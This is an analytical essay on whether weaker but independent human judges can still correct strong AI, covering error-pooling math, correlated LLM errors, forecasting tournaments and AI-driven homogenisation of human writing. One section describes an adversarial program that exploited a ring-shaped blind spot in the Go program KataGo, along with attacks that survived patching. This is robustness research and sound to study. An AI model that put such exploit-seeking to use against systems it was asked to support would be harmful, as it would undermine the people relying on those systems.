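The opposing argument is that any learner with goals and limits has its own standard of what is interesting. A system that can't compute everything has to decide what to compute next, and its goals make some results more useful than others. A system designing batteries would have reason to study some crystals and ignore the rest, whether or not any person found them interesting. Because its memory and computation are limited, it would also still have things to learn. The statistical estimate in *Large Discovery Models* is a simple version of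 such a standard, since the system derived it from its own results.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that observers who approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours short explanations, would eventually agree on which systems are open-ended. Even with the same ability to predict, these observers could care about different things. Two observers might predict an aircraft's wing and paint equally well, but only one might care about the paint.

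The evidence that a machine can rely on its own standard of what is interesting is stronger when people supply a score, because agents can then recover from a plateau without advice. Without a score, the model in the Picbreeder experiment used taste learned from people and still did worse than the people did. The experiment didn't test whether a machine could develop a standard from its own goals alone.

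Even if a machine can develop its own standard of what is interesting, people may not share it. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system could get lost in obscure theorems or useless proteins, and that a superhuman one might keep producing work that is new and learnable by its own standard long after people had stopped understanding it. For its discoveries to matter to people, a system needs information about what they value. OMNI's approach was to ask people as often as necessary, but Safdar and Saadeldin's run lasted only ten weeks, which is too short to show how often that would be.

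## When a weaker but independent judge still corrects errors

An AI may be more accurate than any available person on questions whose answers don't depend on what people value, such as how many passengers a new tram line will carry. A less accurate person can still improve the AI's answer if the two tend to make different mistakes, and a short calculation shows how different the mistakes have to be.

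### How much weight a weaker judge deserves

Suppose an AI and a transport planner each estimate the daily passengers on the tram line. Both are unbiased, meaning that over many such questions their errors average out to zero. The standard deviation of the AI's errors, s_A, is 1 (thousand passengers), and the planner's, s_H, is 3. The error correlation, r, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. A combined estimate gives the planner a weight w and the AI a weight 1 − w, and the variance of its error is

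(1 − w)² s_A² + w² s_H² + 2w(1 − w) r s_A s_H.

This is smallest when

w = (s_A² − r s_A s_H) / (s_A² + s_H² − 2 r s_A s_H).

The denominator is positive unless the two judges make identical errors, so the planner's estimate should get a positive weight only if r is below s_A/s_H, which is one third here. When the AI's estimate is 1,000 too high, the planner's is on average 1,000 × r × s_H/s_A too high. At r = 1/3 that is also 1,000, so the planner's estimate differs from the AI's only by noise. At a lower r, the planner's estimate is on average below the AI's, in the direction of the truth.

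| Error correlation | Best weight on the planner | Cut in error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −7% | 3.6% |

The weight in the last row is negative because, at r = 0.5, the planner overshoots by 1,500 on average when the AI overshoots by 1,000. A planner's estimate above the AI's therefore suggests that the truth is lower than both. Using the negative weight would require knowing r quite precisely.

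If the errors are independent, giving the planner any weight between 0 and 20 percent improves on the AI alone. More weight than that makes the estimate worse, and a plain average of the two estimates has 2.5 times the AI's error variance. The calculation also assumes that both judges are unbiased. If the AI and the planner both learned from the same optimistic official forecasts, no choice of weights would remove the optimism.

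If the errors of any two copies of the AI have a correlation of 0.9, the average of n copies has 0.9 + 0.1/n times the error variance of one copy. Ten copies cut the variance by 9 percent, and no number of copies can cut it by more than 10 percent. Adding to a single copy one independent planner whose errors are three times as large also cuts the variance by 10 percent. Using the planner with an unlimited number of copies cuts it by 18 percent, nearly the sum of the two separate cuts.

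### Votes and crowds

The best-known result about combining weak judges is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If independent voters are each right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the number of voters grows. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 65 percent of the time with 3 voters, 75 percent with 11, and about 98 percent with 101. If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group does worse.

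Condorcet's voters are equally accurate, but an AI and its human critics may not be. Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time and a person 60 percent. Starting from even odds, the AI's verdict makes its answer 9 times as likely as the alternative, while a person's verdict makes theirs 1.5 times as likely. Five independent people who all disagree with the AI multiply the odds against it by only 7.6, and a sixth brings this to 11.4, enough to overturn the AI's verdict. So a single weaker judge who gives only a yes or no should never change the decision. The tram planner could help because an estimate on a scale can move a little. A yes-or-no judge would have to say how confident they are to have the same effect.

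Under the social scientist Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem, the squared error of a crowd's average numerical guess equals the average squared error of its members' guesses minus the variance of those guesses. If the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 120 and 120, their average squared error is 300 and the variance of their guesses is 200, so the squared error of their average guess, 110, is 100.

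This is an algebraic identity, true of any set of numbers, so it doesn't imply that adding variety will help. If a fourth person guesses 200, the variance of the guesses rises more than eightfold, but the crowd's squared error rises more than tenfold, to 1,056, because the new guess is far off. Variety helps only when individual accuracy doesn't fall too much, as with the planner.

Lu Hong and Page proved a bolder theorem in 2004, which people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, problem solvers take turns improving a solution until nobody can improve it further, and a randomly chosen group does better than a group of the best individuals. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that the result depends on assumptions unrelated to diversity or ability, such as the existence of clones of the solvers. The paper gives counterexamples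 without some of the assumptions. Under assumptions it considers more realistic, it also proves an opposite theorem in which ability matters much more.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* gives the theorem's use of clones as a reason to doubt its result for human teams, since the best people in a field are not copies of one person. A thousand copies of one AI model are much closer to what Hong and Page assumed. But their theorem also assumes that whenever the group is stuck short of the best solution, somebody in the pool can improve on it, and it is disputed whether people can still do that for a strong AI.

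### How often models make the same mistakes

Using different models instead of copies of one model should lower the error correlation, but by less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models on another 14,000. Among the 349 models, two that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent expected by chance. Among the 71 models, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

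Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for those similarities. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. When the key is wrong, good models will agree on the true answer and be marked wrong together, and such questions make up a larger share of a better model's errors. Some wrong options also tempt everybody, including people, so agreement above the random rate doesn't by itself prove that models share a peculiar way of thinking.

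The team also measured something close to r. Twenty models and the researchers themselves rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models, the differences between their ratings and the researchers' had a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula for copies, averaging an unlimited number of such models would cut the error variance by 35 percent, compared with 10 percent for copies correlated at 0.9. The true correlation is probably somewhat lower than 0.65, because any mistake in a human rating shifts the differences for all the models in the same direction.

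Shared errors also make models poor judges of one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement among 15 models. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Fifteen independent models that were each right only 75 percent of the time would have reached 98 percent by majority vote. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, which the paper presents as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. That is weak evidence, because at least one of 15 random guessers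 would be right on 98.7 percent of questions with four options.

Combining models helps when their errors differ enough. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested combinations of models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament and found that the best models to combine were accurate and weakly correlated with the others. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. It also cites an experiment in which discussion improved the accuracy of groups of different models but not of groups that used a single model.

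### What happens when people work with AI

A person who sees the AI's answer before deciding is no longer an independent judge, and most experiments on human-AI teams have this design. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference in performance divided by its standard deviation. On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

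The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the teams outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). Decision tasks showed losses, while tasks such as writing or making images showed gains too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than those of 2026, and AI outperforming people has become more common since.

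Two tasks from one of these experiments show why the split arises. In sorting bird photographs, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent and the teams 90 percent. If the errors were independent, at least one of the two was right on 95 percent of the photographs, so the teams achieved much of the possible gain. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right only 55 percent of the time and the teams 69 percent. At that level of skill, an independent person's disagreement would raise the chance that the AI was wrong only from 27 to 31 percent, so people who overruled it usually made things worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

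Explanations and confidence levels from the AI made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that few of the experiments were designed to let people learn, for example by telling them whether their answers had been right. There was tentative evidence that teams did better in experiments that gave this feedback, and explanations were associated with gains only when people also got feedback. The experiments also differed in other ways, so these findings need a direct test.

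Newer trials point the same way, though they are small. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot in which people used AI to forecast questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. Most either deferred to the model and matched its performance, or used it to confirm an earlier guess and did worse than the model alone. A minority reasoned in a way that complemented the model, and matched or beat the market.

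*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a 2026 comparison of forecasts about business ventures, avoids the problem of deference because people and models judged separately. Combining the best human expert with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave predictions with a correlation of 0.67 with the results, lower than the model's alone, and every larger combination also did worse than the model. The researchers used standard methods such as adding up the judges' rankings, which normally count every judge equally. If the errors are independent, equal weighting helps only when the weaker judge's errors are less than about 1.7 times as large as the stronger one's. The result is therefore good evidence against simple averaging, but it doesn't rule out a gain from giving the expert a small weight.

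### Forecasting tournaments in 2026

Forecasting is a good place to look for independent human errors because events eventually show who was right and nobody can look up the answer in advance. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal cup of the forecasting website Metaculus for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the forecasts extended only about four months ahead. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

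Other comparisons also put the best AI systems near the best people. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI that follows market prices will move whenever the market does, and describes a case in which news moved the markets but the superforecasters barely reacted, and the superforecasters turned out to be right. One case proves little, but it illustrates the kind of difference that would make a human forecast worth adding.

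The cleanest test has been a series in which Metaculus's professional forecasters (Pros) answer the same questions as teams of bots. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20, so they typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the Pros did. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, the ten best bots averaged −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the following season. The Pros were ahead in both 2026 seasons, but luck could easily explain the margins.

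Pooling should help most when forecasters are nearly equal in skill. Metaculus did not score a combined forecast in its spring analysis, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how well one would have done. If the bots give an event 60 percent and the Pros 80 percent, the average is 70 percent, and the logarithm of 70 percent is higher than the average of the logarithms of 60 and 80 percent. The averaged forecast therefore always scores at least midway between the two teams, and higher when they disagree.

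For spring 2026, half the gap is 0.6 points. Judging by the width of the interval, the two teams' scores on a question typically differed by about 18 points, which can add at most another 0.4 points to the gain from averaging. So averaging in the Pros' forecasts would have improved the bots' score by between 0.6 and 1 point, or about 1 percent more probability on what happened. The same average would have scored slightly below the Pros alone. The gap on these 99 questions is so small that on another set the Pros could easily gain from averaging instead of the bots.

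The Pros are also not a purely human control. *Tetlock Among the Machines* notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, which probably raises the correlation between their errors and the bots'. The Pros could also see one another's forecasts, so the ten of them provide less independent evidence than ten independent judges would.

Adding more bots was no substitute. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but larger teams scored worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The maker of one bot in the top spring team included xAI's Grok because Grok's errors had a low correlation with those of the other models.

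People may have more to add on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but the experts its author consulted thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on conditional ones. They expected it to improve at these gradually.

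### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

A system can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that its copies share. KataGo is a Go program that, like AlphaGo Zero, learned mostly from self-play, and at full strength it normally beats even top professionals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a program trained specifically to beat KataGo. The adversary learned to exploit a weakness in how KataGo handles groups of stones that form a ring.

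The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as though the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. A Go expert on the research team learned to carry out this attack without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong program, and won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on a popular Go server.

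The weakness was hard to remove. KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers could adapt the attack each time. A new adversary won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version. Another won 56 percent against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 continuations before each move.

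This is strong evidence for the value of independence. More self-play had not corrected KataGo's error, and a second program of the same type might not have revealed it either, since Leela Zero fell for the same attack. A search with a different aim from playing good Go exposed the error.

The KataGo result is much weaker evidence for the value of people, because a machine found the attack and the human expert copied it. The researchers chose to look for a weakness, which nobody had programmed KataGo to do, but another machine could run such a search routinely. In the weighting formula, an independent judge is one whose errors are unrelated to the AI's. The adversary doesn't fit that definition, because its training pushed it towards KataGo's errors. The result also doesn't imply that a person's opinion about an ordinary position would improve KataGo's play.

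### Whether people have to recognise the AI's mistakes

The results on fake hotel reviews suggest an objection to this. A person's independent view helps only if somebody can tell when the AI is wrong, and people get worse at this as the AI becomes more capable than they are.

Pooling avoids part of the problem because nobody has to know which estimate of the tram's passenger numbers is better. It only requires knowing how large the two judges' errors have been and how strongly they correlate, then applying the same weight every time. The human forecaster should preferably not see the AI's answer.

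Disagreement can also help locate an AI's errors. Suppose an AI is right on 99 percent of yes-or-no questions and a person is independently right on 80 percent. They disagree on about 21 percent of the questions, and those contain 80 percent of the AI's errors. Using a slower and more reliable check on only the disputed questions would catch most of the AI's errors, even though the person is wrong in 96 percent of the disputes. But if the person is right on only 20 percent of the questions that the AI gets wrong, checking the disputes is no better than checking a fifth of the questions at random.

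The objection is right that the benefit shrinks as the gap grows. If the planner's errors are 10 times as large as the AI's, even complete independence cuts the error variance by only 1 percent, and the planner's estimate should get a positive weight only if r is below 0.1. Estimating r that precisely takes about 400 past questions with known answers. With 100, the margin of error would be about 0.2 in either direction, too wide to tell whether the planner was helping. The alarm also takes more checks for each error it finds. When the AI is 99 percent accurate, it takes about 26 checks to find one of its errors. At 99.99 percent, it takes about 2,500, which would be worthwhile only where a single error is very serious.

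However, the gap in skill can differ by kind of question. In spring 2026, the bots did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although the samples were small. Setting a separate weight for each kind of question would preserve human input where it still helps, if there are enough past cases of each kind.

Both remedies also need a way to eventually settle who was right. Go has a final score, a forecast has an outcome, and a formal proof has a checker. Medicine often has no such clear test. If a doctor and an AI disagree about a treatment, the patient can follow only one of the plans, and nobody finds out how the other would have turned out.

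## Whether AI use makes machine and human work more alike

If the transport planner worked with the AI for years and came to share enough of its mistakes, the planner's estimate would stop improving the AI's forecast, even if the estimate were as accurate as before. Similarly, a scriptwriter who thinks of the same plots as a chatbot has none to add. If people's own writing becomes more like that of models, it will add less variety to the training data of later models, even though it counts as human data.

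Researchers use "homogenisation" to mean a fall in the variety of ideas or expressions. It can happen among models or among people, and people can also become more like the models they use. Models share many of their factual errors, but researchers need a different way to measure similarity on questions with no single right answer.

### Measuring variety

Most studies begin by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 when their lists, treated as arrows, point the same way, and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. The average over all pairs in a collection measures how alike the texts are.

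Very different sets of texts can have the same average similarity. Suppose two texts on the same topic have a similarity of 0.9 if they express the same idea and 0.7 if they don't. If 70 percent of the texts share one idea and the rest each have an idea of their own, the average is about 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if every text expressed the same idea in slightly more varied words.

The alternative is to label the idea in each text and count how often each idea appears. The effective number of ideas is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each idea's share. Four equally common ideas give 4, but if one has a 70 percent share and the others 10 percent each, the effective number is 2.6. This measure depends on how the labeler decides whether two ideas are the same.

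Both measures also need a baseline. A similarity of 0.8 is high if people answering the same question would score 0.5, but not if they would also score 0.8.

### Twenty-five models on the subject of time

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the most cited evidence that models produce similar output. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had put to GPT-4, such as requests for a poem or a business idea. They selected 100 and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times, and the paper reports 25 of these models in detail. The researchers also asked people how many reasonable answers each question allowed, and 81 percent of the replies were three or more.

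When one model answered the same question 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in China and the United States, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

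In the paper's best-known example, the 25 models wrote 1,250 metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the answers formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety, but 61 percent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers need to change how they train models. They warn that a team of different models may offer less variety than its users expect, and that people who see such answers every day may begin to think alike.

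The study doesn't establish the cause. Shared training data and synthetic text from other models are possible explanations, and the study's data suggest that reinforcement learning may be another. The researchers had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers, and people often disagreed about which of two answers was better. The automatic scoring models that developers use in reinforcement learning matched average human ratings least well when people rated the answers about equally. A model trained on such scores could learn to prefer one of several equally good answers.

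### What a re-analysis left standing

Rylan Schaeffer, who led the 2025 review of model collapse research, then tested these conclusions with a new team in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026). They asked 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about 12 topics, including time. They also re-examined answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models.

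The new data did not support the two clusters. A two-dimensional map captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation in the embeddings, and each of three clustering methods found at least four groups for every topic. A language model then labelled what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers about time, 80.5 percent mentioned a river, 18.4 percent a sculptor, 16.4 percent a pickpocket and 13.6 percent a weaver. Another 33 comparisons, including a glacier and a candle, were rarer. The shares total more than 100 percent because some answers used several metaphors. In the original models' answers, a river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in only 3.3 percent.

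This correction doesn't make the models look much more inventive. The answers that committed to a single metaphor had an effective number of 1.86, where two equally common metaphors would give 2. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several options, and most of those answers came from five models. However, time was an unfavourable topic, because answers from the same model were more alike on time than on any of the other 11 topics.

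Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared their results with pairs of answers to different questions, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them were above 0.8, depending on how the team identified the ideas. Jiang and colleagues found that 61 percent of all pairs were above 0.8, two to three times that share. Some convergence therefore remains, but it is much smaller than it appeared in the original comparison.

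Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so people might choose it almost as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Answers collected before ChatGPT's release would avoid this problem, if any exist for similar questions.

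The re-analysis also casts doubt on the claim that only new training can help. Min-p is a poor test of what users can do, because the human ratings its inventors collected don't show that it increases variety. Schaeffer and colleagues instead reworded the request, telling the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery. This nearly tripled a measure of how many independent directions the embeddings spread in, from 44 to 120. Among the answers the labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the number of answers the model couldn't classify doubled. Better prompts clearly change the wording and make the most common idea less dominant, but it is less clear that they produce more ideas. The team did not check the quality of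 the answers.

Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but they concede in their paper that the division into rivers and weavers may oversimplify creative expression and that embeddings may miss some kinds of variety.

In the re-analysis, models from competing companies still tend to give the same first idea. This also holds for newer models, since the average similarity of one model's answers in the new sample was 0.805, in line with the original result. It is still unknown whether people's answers would be more varied, which determines how much a human view can add.

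### Stories written with AI

The effect of AI on the variety of people's work is easier to measure, because researchers can give some people AI and others none. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote alone, another third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

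Access to five AI-generated ideas raised the stories' novelty ratings by 8.1 percent and their usefulness ratings by 9.0 percent. Usefulness meant how well a story suited its readers and how likely it was to become a publishable book. Before the experiment, every writer took a short creativity test that asked for ten words as different from one another as possible. Writers with low scores gained the most from AI, and those with the highest scores gained almost nothing.

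The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the other stories in its group rose by 0.9 points with one AI idea and by 0.7 with five. The rise was about a tenth of the 8.1-point gap between the most and least typical stories written without AI. The effect is modest, but it came from a single session in which most writers took only one or a few suggestions.

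Suppose writers working alone each choose one of 50 plots at random, while a chatbot offers everyone one of the same five good plots. Each writer who asks gets a better plot, but the chance that two stories share a plot rises from 2 to 20 percent. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off. Raters in their study saw only six stories each, so they had little chance to notice repetition. If most published stories started from the same suggestions, readers would probably stop finding them new, and the gain in novelty would shrink.

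*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) studied how the division of work between people and AI affects how similar their stories are. In the experiment, 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story alone and, on a second day, another with ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers randomly assigned how the work was divided on the second day. Both similarity measures in the table compare each story with the average of the others in its group.

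| How the students worked | Similarity of stories | Similarity of genres |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone (first day) | 0.647 | 0.532 |
| Student planned, AI drafted and edited | 0.710 | 0.533 |
| Student and AI worked together throughout | 0.743 | 0.527 |
| AI did everything, student approved | 0.779 | 0.592 |

When the AI led, each story combined an average of 4.1 genres, compared with 3.5 in the students' own stories. As a group, the AI-led stories were still less varied, because the AI pushed different writers towards the same mixtures. Measured against the students' first-day stories, they also did worse in overall quality ratings than stories by students who worked with the AI throughout.

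Nearly half of the rise in story similarity appeared even when the students planned the story and the AI only wrote it up. Because the mix of genres didn't change in that group, much of this rise probably reflects the AI's prose style rather than a loss of ideas. The comparison with the first day is less reliable than the comparison among the three AI groups. Everyone wrote without AI first, so practice may have changed their second story, while students were assigned to the AI groups at random. The study used ChatGPT 3.5, and a newer model might affect similarity differently.

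### Writing and speech outside experiments

A growing share of published text is written or edited with language models. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites an estimate that authors used them on at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. It also cites estimates that, by late 2024, about 14 percent of the text of United Nations press releases and up to 24 percent of the text of corporate ones was AI-assisted. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that AI-assisted text can change a language community even if no developer retrains a model on it, because people read it and may reuse its phrases.

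They also cite evidence that AI influences people's writing style and opinions. In a 2025 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI writing suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. In an earlier experiment, Jakesch and colleagues had people write with a model set up to favour one side of a debate. The model changed both the arguments they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. This experiment is more relevant to the worry about independent judges, because a changed opinion can remain after a person stops using the AI.

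Speech is useful evidence for the same reason, since people in conversation usually aren't consulting a chatbot. In a preprint by Yakura and colleagues, words typical of language models became more frequent in unscripted speech after ChatGPT's release. That trend alone could have other causes, such as ordinary changes in fashion, but the researchers also found that brief exposure to a chatbot's word choices led people to adopt them. Still, vocabulary is weak evidence about ideas, because people can pick up a chatbot's words without adopting the views it expresses.

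### What scientists choose to study

The largest study of AI and variety concerns science, and most of the period it covers predates chatbots. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, later published in Nature. A language model identified the 0.75 percent that used AI. Many of these used older methods such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories.

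In one study, scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. To compare the range of topics, the researchers computed embeddings for samples of papers with and without AI and measured the diameter of the region each sample covered. The median diameter was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Follow-on engagement among scientists was 22 percent lower for AI research. The amount of available data explained much of where scientists used AI, while a topic's popularity and funding explained little.

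This is solid evidence that AI research covers less ground than an equal amount of other research, but weaker evidence that AI has narrowed science as a whole, which is how Hao and colleagues describe it. Adding AI papers to the literature cannot reduce the ground it covers. The literature would narrow only if scientists abandoned other topics to do AI work, which is plausible given the rewards, but a comparison of the two kinds of papers doesn't show it. The mechanism also differs from the one in the story experiments. A support vector machine doesn't suggest ideas to scientists, but it works best where there is a lot of data, so the scientists who use it gather in those areas. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the first papers that used generative AI, but they call this part of their analysis preliminary.

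### Go players after AlphaGo

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman Go program to estimate the quality of each move and compare it with the program's own choice. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals' moves improved significantly. Players also made previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became more strongly associated with good play.

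The Go study and the story experiments seem to conflict partly because they measured different things. Shin and colleagues compared moves with the historical record, while the story researchers compared stories with one another. If a program recommended a new opening and 200 professionals adopted it, the opening would be novel at first, but the professionals' games would become more alike. Doshi and Hauser found that the same stories were more novel but less varied, and something similar could have happened in Go. Still, checking a move against 70 years of professional games is a stricter test of novelty than asking a rater who has read six stories.

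Also, players who studied a self-taught program such as AlphaGo Zero could find moves outside the human tradition, whereas a chatbot's story ideas usually stay close to what people typically write. Language models can do better when a search program scores a great many of their attempts, as in FunSearch, but the writers received only a chatbot's first few suggestions.

Go players can also find out whether an unusual move works, because games have winners. They have a reason to play differently from others, since opponents can prepare for familiar moves. The story writers had no such incentive. Scientists may even have an incentive to crowd into data-rich topics, if papers on those topics are quicker to write and easier to get cited.

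Whether the person or the AI begins the work also matters, and this condition has the best experimental support. In Hosanagar and Ahn's study, the students who planned their own stories produced the most varied set of stories among the three groups that used AI. Go professionals do even more without AI. They study with programs at home but play tournament games without help, so each player has to understand an idea well enough to use it alone. Most writing experiments, by contrast, measure only what people produce while the AI is helping them.

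Researchers could adapt the tournament arrangement to test whether AI use makes people less independent. They could randomly assign people to work with or without AI help for a year, then ask both groups to write stories and make forecasts alone. The stories would show whether the AI-assisted group's ideas had become more alike. The forecasts would show whether that group's errors had moved closer to the AI's, and so whether its members could still correct the AI.

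## How population size, variety and contact affect innovation

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that innovation emerges from whole societies, as people copy one another and make slight changes, rather than from the talented few who often get the credit. They describe such a society as a collective brain, and nobody in it needs to know everything the group knows. For example, the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers of the Congo Basin, use 32 medicinal plants, but according to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, no individual in the study knew all 32.

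*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, a later paper on the theory, attributes large leaps in innovation mostly to luck and new combinations of existing ideas, and only rarely to someone reasoning out the causes. On this account, the pace of innovation depends on how many others each person learns from, how accurately they copy, and how much their ideas and skills differ. A million copies of one AI model form a large population whose members can copy one another perfectly but vary little.

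### How many learners a skill needs

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) calculated how many learners a society needs to maintain a difficult skill, such as making fishing nets. In the model, each generation of learners tries to copy the best net-maker. Most end up worse than her, because watching her work reveals only part of what she knows. Occasionally, a lucky mistake or an experiment makes a learner better than her.

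Henrich describes the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the upper side. Its peak, where results are most common, lies α below the skill of the best net-maker, and β measures how widely the results scatter. The best of N results lies on average β(0.577 + ln N) above the peak. The next generation copies that person, so average skill changes in each generation by

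Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill stays constant when the number of learners, N, equals exp(α/β − 0.577), and declines when N is smaller. If α/β is 8, only about 1 learner in 3,000 surpasses the expert, and the critical population is about 1,700. Skill then improves by 0.87β per generation in a society of 4,000 learners and falls by 0.74β in a society of 800. An easier skill, with α/β at 6, needs only about 230 learners, so a society of 800 would keep improving it.

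A wider spread of results helps the population, even though most of the results are mistakes. If α stays the same and β rises by a fifth, the critical population in the first example falls from 1,700 to about 440. Learners benefit from one another's errors as long as they make different ones and can recognise those that turn out to be improvements.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, a Tasmanian site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools was 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared from the record.

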